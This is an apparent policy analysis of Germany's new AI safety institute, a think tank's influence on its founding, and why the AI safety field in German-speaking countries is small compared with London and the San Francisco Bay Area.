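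It is also hard to tell who leads the institute. The AI & Data Summit and Quantum Summit scheduled a discussion in Berlin for 23 September on building a German institute (*Panel*, 2026). The programme listed the vice-president of the Federal Network Agency, a head of department at the BSI and a deputy director from the British institute, but none of them had a title at AISI Deutschland. Bitkom had recommended first finding an internationally respected technical director, who would then choose the founding team.

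Several cities still hope to host the institute in its second phase. Saarland has offered to cover the rent temporarily if it moves to Saarbrücken, where DFKI and a large cybersecurity research centre are based. Bavaria proposed Munich, and members of the Bundestag suggested Dresden and Darmstadt. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because an institute that advises ministries at short notice, sometimes on classified matters, should be close to them. This is a good argument for locating the advisory work there, but a weaker one for the laboratory, which could test models from anywhere with a secure connection.

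### KIRA's requests and the outcome

| KIRA's request | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A national institute | Yes |
| Scientific advice to the government | Yes, this is one of its official tasks |
| A narrow focus on national security | Partly: the work began with cybersecurity, but the government plans a broader remit |
| No regulatory powers | Yes for the institute, but both agencies at its core have such powers |
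| A clear division of labour with the Federal Network Agency | No, the agency is half of the institute's core |
| A federally owned GmbH | No decision |
| Freedom to pay above public-sector scales | No announced exemption |
| Later access to classified material | No announced rule |
| A budget similar to Britain's, around €60 million a year | No published figure |
| Membership of the international network | Planned, with contacts to Britain, France and the AI Office |

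KIRA got the features that were already standard for such institutes and part of the British model, namely advice to the government, testing without regulatory powers and cooperation with foreign partners. The government has not yet adopted the proposals for adapting that model to German law, and it ignored the request to keep the institute separate from the Federal Network Agency.

This last point could cause practical problems. If an American developer voluntarily shows AISI Deutschland an unreleased model and the testers discover a serious fault, the Federal Network Agency can ask the European Commission to use its enforcement powers against the developer, provided the agency needs this for its own market supervision. Pralle and colleagues think a developer might therefore prefer not to show the institute anything. They suggest passing only general findings to the two agencies, without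 information about individual companies. That seems difficult as long as the two agencies form the institute.

Wählisch fears the opposite problem, that the institute's work will be wasted if it finds a serious danger and no authority has to act on it. He wants the government to decide in advance when the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office must step in. Developers would presumably dislike such a rule, but the government could limit it to severe dangers and publish it beforehand, so that companies know which results could lead to official action.

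The current arrangement has advantages too. Two existing agencies can start within weeks, while a new GmbH with special rules on pay needs a law and a director. France also built its institute from four existing organizations, including one with expertise in regulation. Germany's first phase looks more like the French institute than the British one that Wildberger named as the model.

### Advocacy, foreign example or alarm?

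The main argument for KIRA's influence is that it was early and its article reached the Chancellery. The Chancellor chairs the council that made the decision. KIRA also had more than a year to talk to officials, and it doesn't have to list every conversation in the Lobbyregister.

But there is no sign that the article led to anything in 2025. The interior ministry and the digital ministry later founded the institute together. KIRA had written to the digital ministry's predecessor, which was also responsible for transport, but did not send the article to the interior ministry. The government has so far rejected or left open the proposals that would be easiest to trace to KIRA, though it could still adopt some of them in the second phase.

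The example of other states better explains why Germany chose an institute. Germany had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to support such institutes, Britain and France had them, and German ministers named the British institute as their model. Joint statements with both countries had also prepared Germany's entry into the international network. However, Germany had left its promise unfulfilled for two years, so the foreign example doesn't explain why the government acted in June 2026.

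The alarm over Mythos explains the timing of the decision. The National Security Council decided to create the institute after assessing the danger the model posed to cybersecurity, and gave it a task that matched this concern. But the government could have responded by giving the BSI more money or buying better defences instead. To choose an institute, it had to be aware of the idea already, and by then KIRA, the researchers, DFKI's head and several foreign governments had made it familiar.

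Most likely, then, the new models gave the government a reason to act, and it copied a solution from abroad. KIRA helped make that solution known in Berlin, which may have made the decision quicker or easier. Germany would probably have founded an institute in 2026 even without KIRA, though this is a judgement about timing and motives that the public documents do not prove.

The attack on Hugging Face and the British institute's own accident can't have caused the Council's decision, because both happened in July, after the Council had made it. They may have made the ministries hurry to open the institute in August.

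### What evidence would settle the question?

The ministries' internal drafts from 2025 and early 2026 would be the best evidence of what led to the institute. If the digital ministry was already preparing one before Mythos appeared, the alarm over Mythos only sped up an existing plan. If the drafts included a GmbH modelled on SPRIND and an exemption on pay, KIRA's proposals had probably reached the people who wrote them, even if another ministry later removed those provisions. If the drafts cited only the Seoul promise and visits to London, that would be evidence that Germany was following the foreign example.

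Interviews with the officials involved could also help, particularly if they remembered who first suggested an institute to them. Interviews alone would not be enough, because think tanks have an interest in exaggerating their role and ministers like to present decisions as their own.

Italy is a useful comparison because, like Germany, it had signed the Seoul statement, was outside the network in March 2025, and faced the same new models in 2026. Neither Bitkom's nor Wählisch's list of countries with an institute includes Italy. If Italy still has none in a few years, something particular to Germany must have mattered. This could be advocacy by KIRA and others, but it could also be a larger cybersecurity agency or a more interested digital minister.

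The second phase will provide only limited evidence of the think tanks' influence. If the government chooses a GmbH that is free to set its own salaries, KIRA will be able to cite its 2025 article. But by now both Bitkom and Pralle et al. have recommended much the same thing, and the officials in charge will have learned from experience whether they can hire AI researchers on civil-service salaries.

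### Switzerland and Austria

Neither Switzerland nor Austria appears in Bitkom's or Wählisch's list of countries with an AI safety institute. Both lists are incomplete: Bitkom leaves out India, and Wählisch leaves out China. Their absence therefore does not rule out a smaller state body or a unit inside an existing authority in either country.

The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models in Austria but not in Switzerland. On national security, both countries depend on foreign institutes in the same way that Fox and Leicht described for Germany.

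## How small is the field beside London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and why?

Organizations in the German-speaking countries that work mainly on catastrophic risk from AI probably employ a few dozen people. London and the San Francisco Bay Area each have well over a hundred. Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety staff by country, so these numbers are totals based on a list of organizations and the organizations' own figures. The difference in money is much larger than the difference in staff.

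### Paid staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked at AI safety organizations worldwide in September 2025, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. Of the 2025 total, about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organizations, then visited their websites and estimated how many employees worked on safety.

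His list gives no locations. If all of each organization's FTE are counted at its headquarters, three of the best-known organizations in London total 134 FTE: the British AI Security Institute (75), Google DeepMind (40) and Apollo Research (19). Five in the Bay Area total 116: Anthropic (40), METR, which measures what AI agents can do (31), OpenAI (25), and Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), both in Berkeley (10 each). Both areas also have other organizations.

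The list includes the Simon Institute in Geneva, with 10 FTE, but not KIRA, interface, Pour Demain or the research groups at ETH, in Tübingen and in Potsdam. Other figures fill some of the gaps. KIRA declared 2.25 FTE for lobbying in 2025, SAIGE had two full-time people by the summer of 2026, and Andriushchenko's group in Tübingen consists of him and four doctoral students. With the Simon Institute, that makes about 19 people. This total leaves out KIRA's other work, Pour Demain and interface's AI team, but even twice as many people would be less than a third of the staff of the three London organizations.

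All these figures are rough, but none of the following corrections would close the gap. A CHAI researcher told McAleese that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not 10. A member of the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTE worked on the most advanced AI. McAleese also lists Apart Research twice. Bitkom's staff figure for the British institute, from June 2026, is more than three times McAleese's. Some of that difference is probably growth, and some comes from his attempt to count only safety work.

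### Members of the effective altruism movement

Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* covers people in the effective altruism movement rather than AI safety staff. Of its respondents, 34.4 per cent lived in the United States, 13.5 per cent in Britain, 7.0 per cent in Germany and 5.8 per cent in the Netherlands. London had 6.7 per cent, almost as many as all of Germany, and the Bay Area had 5.7 per cent.

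Germany does better relative to its population than these shares suggest. Per inhabitant, the United States had only about a fifth more respondents than Germany, while Britain had more than twice as many and the Netherlands almost four times as many. The Bay Area stands out for its concentration of respondents. It has less than a tenth of Germany's population but had about four fifths as many respondents.

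People choose whether to answer the survey, and an energetic local organizer can raise a city's share by reminding people to take it. Small differences between countries therefore mean little. But Germany clearly has a fair number of people interested in effective altruism, so a lack of sympathizers can't be the main reason it has so few AI safety organizations.

### German student groups and MIT

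A German organizer complained in *Call for action for German university groups!* that no student effective altruism group in the country had 30 or more active members. The undated post includes a plan for the semester that began in April 2022, so the organizer probably wrote it a few weeks earlier. A strong group had a core of four or five friends, and the average was closer to two and a half organizers. The national newsletter had about 270 subscribers, while the organizer recalled that Yale's had thousands.

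MIT AI Alignment, the AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology near Boston, reported more than 300 active members in October 2026 and more than 1,300 people in its online chat. (It uses the abbreviation MAIA, as does an unrelated group in Munich.) Members can use an office around the clock and get free computing power for research. New members must have completed an eight-week course or have similar experience.

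The two figures are not really comparable. One is about effective altruism and the other about AI safety, and public interest in AI grew enormously in the more than four years between them. MIT is also one of the world's most selective technical universities, and its group accepts people from across the Boston area, including students at other universities. The German claim is also out of date. By 2024 EA Germany reported local groups with up to 50 active members, though it did not say whether the largest were student groups.

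A comment under the German post allows a fairer comparison. An organizer at Georgia Tech, an American technical university, had started an effective altruism group there in April 2021 with about eight people in an online course. A year later, 62 people were taking the introductory course, 27 were in a reading group and 36 were taking a course on AI safety. Some people may have been counted more than once, and course participants are not necessarily active members. Still, this was the same kind of group in the same semester, and it was several times as large as any in Germany.

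### Kairos and Safe AI Germany

Kairos is an American organization that supports AI safety student groups and runs training programmes. Kairos (2026) announced on 2 September that it had raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. SAIGE, the closest German counterpart, started the same year with its director's own money.

Kairos has $25 million a year, more than fifty times EA Germany's core budget for 2024 and more than a hundred times the donations KIRA received in 2025. It expects to accept well over 500 people in the current round of SPAR, a programme in which newcomers do research under a mentor. About 6,000 people applied, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos also supports more than 100 organizers of student groups per semester, up from 15 in its early days.

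But Kairos had only three employees in January 2026, when SAIGE started with one full-time person. By September Kairos had 12 and wanted 18 by the end of the year. It had existed since mid-2024 and could show donors that its programmes worked. It had identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs in AI safety after attending them, about four times the 19 people counted above. An AI agent searched for the former participants, and Kairos then checked each case by hand.

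Kairos also works internationally, and says it supported 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries in the autumn of 2025. SAIGE's technical lead is one of Kairos's mentors. Some of the $50 million will therefore probably reach Germany, and a student in Bonn can apply to SPAR as well as to SAIGE's incubator.

| | German-speaking countries | Britain | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
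| Safety staff in selected organizations (FTE, 2025) | 10 (Simon Institute) | 134 (three in London) | 116 (five in the Bay Area) | McAleese, added up by headquarters |
| Share of effective altruism survey (2024) | 7.0% (Germany only) | 13.5% | 34.4% | Elsey and Moss |
| Budget of a field-building organization, per year | About €360,000 (EA Germany, 2024) | No comparable figure | $25 million (Kairos, from 2026) | EA Germany; Kairos |
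| Places on a research training programme, per round | No published figure (SAIGE) | No comparable figure | Over 500 (SPAR, 2026) | Kairos |
| National institute's budget, per year | No published figure (Germany) | Over €76 million | No comparable figure | Bitkom, June 2026 |

### What counts as AI safety?

The count of about 19 people includes almost no university research. The CHAI researcher who corrected McAleese's figure also raised the more basic objection that many academics work on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organization. Missing these academics affects the count for the German-speaking countries more than for London or the Bay Area, because a larger share of their relevant research happens in ordinary computer science departments.

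No count of this research exists, but its scale can be roughly estimated. In *AI Talent Flows in Germany*, Maham, Heumann and colleagues (2023) found 893 doctoral students in 2022 whose supervisors were among Germany's leading AI researchers. If we assume for illustration that only one in twenty of them worked on attacks, privacy or reliability, that would be about 45 people, more than twice the count above. This figure excludes professors, postdoctoral researchers and Switzerland, where ETH has several groups of this kind.

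A broader definition would probably narrow the gap but not remove it. The figures for London and the Bay Area would rise too, since Imperial College, Stanford and Berkeley all have large computer science departments.

McAleese also counts some British and American policy organizations more generously than German ones. He lists 15 FTE each for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, which mostly study how AI affects people and society today. AlgorithmWatch, which does similar work in Berlin and Zurich, is not on his list. A consistent comparison of Britain and Germany would include both the Ada Lovelace Institute and AlgorithmWatch, or neither.

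### Are the funders and laboratories too far away?

The largest donor and most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, and London has Google DeepMind and the British institute. A researcher who loses a job in Berkeley can look for another nearby, while one in Berlin might have to leave the country. Differences in pay may help this concentration continue. In its job advertisements, Kairos lets people work from anywhere but offers extra pay in the Bay Area and in what it calls other key hubs. It names London, Washington, Boston and New York, but no city in continental Europe.

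The region had also lost the Center on Long-Term Risk to London shortly before most of the present groups began.

Funding is easier to move across borders than people, however. Open Philanthropy paid for the Zurich AI Safety Day and part of Andriushchenko's doctorate. According to the organizer who wrote the call for action, German effective altruism groups had also asked for less money than groups in the United States and Britain. If that was still true when the AI safety groups formed, some of the shortage was due to a lack of applications. Applications take time and experience to write, and in early 2022 the movement in Germany had only just hired its second paid community builder, who worked part-time.

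Proximity to AI companies doesn't guarantee a large safety field either. According to interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), San Francisco has 3.34 AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 inhabitants, Amsterdam has 2.46, and Berlin has fewer than one (2,850 in total). Yet Amsterdam isn't a major centre of AI safety, and McAleese lists no large Dutch organization. In March 2025, AI Safety Netherlands was looking for its founding director, according to a post listed in the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*. Wang decided to start SAIGE only nine months later, so the Dutch were hardly ahead, even though they have far more effective altruists per inhabitant.

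France is a better example of what a few founders can do. McAleese counts 14 FTE at SaferAI, which dates from 2023, and 5 at CeSIA, which dates from 2024. France is as far from California as Germany is, and its government also resisted binding rules for AI models in 2023. Yet within two years these two French organizations had about as many people as all the German-speaking ones counted above.

### Do the researchers emigrate?

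Some of the best-known Germans in AI safety work abroad. Jan Leike led alignment teams at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, and Marius Hobbhahn, who studied in Tübingen, co-founded Apollo Research in London. On the SAIGE funding page, one supporter wrote that the brain drain had been "massive lately", and another wrote that some people leave because Germany has no organizations for them. Similarly, *The AI brain drain* (Kiorri, 2026) argues that many of Europe's best AI researchers, engineers and founders leave, mostly for the United States, Britain or the Gulf states.

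Maham and colleagues followed 396 people who had completed doctorates under leading AI professors in Germany and found that 63 per cent still worked there. Those who left went mainly to the United States, Britain and Switzerland, often to large technology companies offering high salaries and research budgets. Science|Business' *Study shows how Germany gains* (2023) reports that more than half of the current and former doctoral students in the sample had taken their first degree abroad, and that almost half of the international graduates left Germany afterwards.

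The study relied on LinkedIn profiles, which covered 58 per cent of the students. People with international careers may be more likely to have one, so the true share of students who stayed may be higher.

More recent figures are mixed. interface's *Germany's AI Divide* (2026) cites earlier research that found more AI specialists leaving Germany for Switzerland, Britain and the United States than arriving from them. But interface's *Talent in, Talent out* reports that more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the reverse, for the first time in its data. Both findings can be true, because the second is newer and covers Europe as a whole. Science|Business (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and engineers in Germany rose by 65 per cent in one year, to more than 17,000. A rise that fast is probably due in part to people changing their job titles, and to errors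 by the language model that sorted the profiles, which was right about 80 per cent of the time in a test.

Emigration therefore cannot explain most of the gap. If a third of Germany's thousands of trained people leave, two thirds still remain. AI safety specialists may well leave more often than other AI researchers, because most of the jobs they want are abroad, but nobody has measured this. If they do, emigration is as much a result of the small field as a cause of it.

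Some of the emigrants move to another German-speaking country, so the region does not lose them. In the effective altruism survey, 62 per cent of respondents living in Switzerland came from another country, most often Germany.

### Student life

The call for action offers three reasons why German effective altruism groups stayed small. American students often live on campus, play on university teams and keep in touch with the university after they graduate, while German students tend to stick with the people they met in their first lecture. Many German student groups also let everyone vote on decisions without having to carry them out. This is democratic, but members get no title to put on a CV and so have less reason to do the work. Effective altruism also involves a lot of reading, which is not very appealing to students who have just finished studying for exams.

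Commenters added that Oxford and Cambridge select unusually ambitious students, whereas talented Germans are spread over many universities. Because there are no tuition fees, some German students enrol for the administrative advantages and hardly attend. Many groups also met in English, which can put newcomers off.

The post contains evidence against the first of these explanations. Enactus, a network of student projects, had 1,700 members in 35 German cities, or about 48 per group. German students will join a large group if they like what it does. The Rotterdam effective altruism group had a board of six and six committees, so a group in continental Europe could also become large. The organizer at Georgia Tech thought the most important factors were advertising the course on as many mailing lists and in as many group chats as possible, and then running it, which any German group with enough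 volunteers can do.

The boredom explanation is more convincing for effective altruism than for AI safety, because a computer science student who reads about deceptive models learns something useful for a career. According to SAIGE, the Saarland group's talk with Anthropic drew a large audience, although Saarbrücken is not a large university city. Filling a lecture hall once is easier than keeping 30 people busy for a year, but lack of interest does not seem to be the problem there.

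### Well-paid engineering jobs

SAIGE argues that technical graduates in Germany go almost exclusively into traditional jobs, such as mechanical engineering, which employs 1.3 million people. Robert Kralisch, an organizer of AI Safety Camp, says German culture discourages people from taking career risks.

Only a minority of AI specialists work in traditional industry, however. Of the roughly 117,000 AI professionals that interface counts in Germany, including people in less specialized roles, nearly 18,000 (15 per cent) work in car making, industrial manufacturing and electronics. IT services employ about 27,000, and universities and research institutes together employ about 20,000. The claim that traditional industry takes nearly everyone may be true of engineers in general, but not of people who already know how to build AI systems.

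The Bay Area fits this explanation even less well. Technology companies there pay far more than German car makers, yet it has one of the two largest concentrations of safety researchers. High salaries in other jobs therefore do not prevent a safety field from growing. The difference is that an AI company in San Francisco may hire the same person for safety research at a similar salary. Kairos also offers general staff in the Bay Area up to $200,000 a year, while the technical lead of SAIGE in Germany began as a volunteer.

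So the pay gap between safety work and ordinary work probably matters more than the ordinary salary. If this is right, a few secure and decently paid positions would attract more German engineers than introductory courses would. The difficulty may not be unique to Germany. The organizer of AI Safety Tokyo sees Japan as similar, with many engineers and a similar economy, and says his group has struggled to expand for years, though one group is weak evidence.

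### A debate about rights and industry

German politicians mostly discussed AI in terms of fundamental rights, data protection and competitiveness, and public money went to those subjects. Around 2020, a student who wanted to work on the dangers of AI could find a job dealing with discrimination or product certification much more easily than one dealing with loss of control.

This probably delayed the field in Germany, but Britain had the same debate. The Ada Lovelace Institute has existed since 2018, and London still became a centre of AI safety. The two subjects can compete for officials' time, as AlgorithmWatch complains, but organizations working on both can still grow. France also has the same European data protection law as Germany and a similar interest in national AI companies. Perhaps British politicians met people who worried about catastrophic risk earlier because those people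 were already at Oxford, Cambridge and Google DeepMind.

The best-supported of the five explanations are the distance from laboratories and funders, and the small number of people who tried to start anything before 2023. These reinforce each other, because an early group attracts a grant, the grant pays for jobs, and the jobs attract the next founders. Emigration and engineering salaries matter more once the field is already small, because a graduate who finds no safety job at home will either move away or take a job outside the field.

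### Does the size matter?

A few people may be enough for policy work. The federal government has only a handful of officials who deal with advanced AI. Two or three well-informed people can know all of them, and ten more lobbyists in Berlin would mostly be asking for meetings with the same officials. KIRA, a think tank, had only a few employees when its director became a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice.

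Some research, such as PostTrainBench in Tübingen, needs few people. But testing unreleased models takes engineers, biologists, security experts and a good relationship with the developers, so a group of five cannot replace an institute with 250 employees. Researchers also benefit from having colleagues nearby who work on similar problems and can find mistakes early.

Enlarging the field does not necessarily make AI safer. In a discussion under Kairos's announcement, one critic asked how Kairos would prevent the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. The organizer of a university group replied, roughly, that a programme can improve the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers even if it adds equally to both groups. If 90 researchers make AI more capable and 10 work on safety, adding one to each group enlarges the first by about 1 per cent and the second by 10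 per cent. But if companies can only release a powerful model once somebody has made it reasonably reliable, the extra safety researcher may speed up the release. The critic would therefore prefer more political work and a programme that encourages people to leave jobs where they do harm. On this view, the German-speaking countries need their own version of Kairos less than they need more people who can advise governments.

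The main arguments against staying small concern funding and exhaustion. KIRA depends heavily on one foundation, SAIGE on its director, and SatisfIA on part-time volunteers. EA Germany has already had to ask private donors to make up for a reduced grant.

Growth alone does not end an organization's dependence on one funder. Kairos has 12 employees, but its whole $50 million budget comes from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities in 2028, Kairos would have the same problem EA Germany had, with many more salaries to pay. Unlike EA Germany, Kairos knows its income for two years, which is long enough to hire people and have them look for other donors. For KIRA, a second large donor would probably be worth more than another employee.
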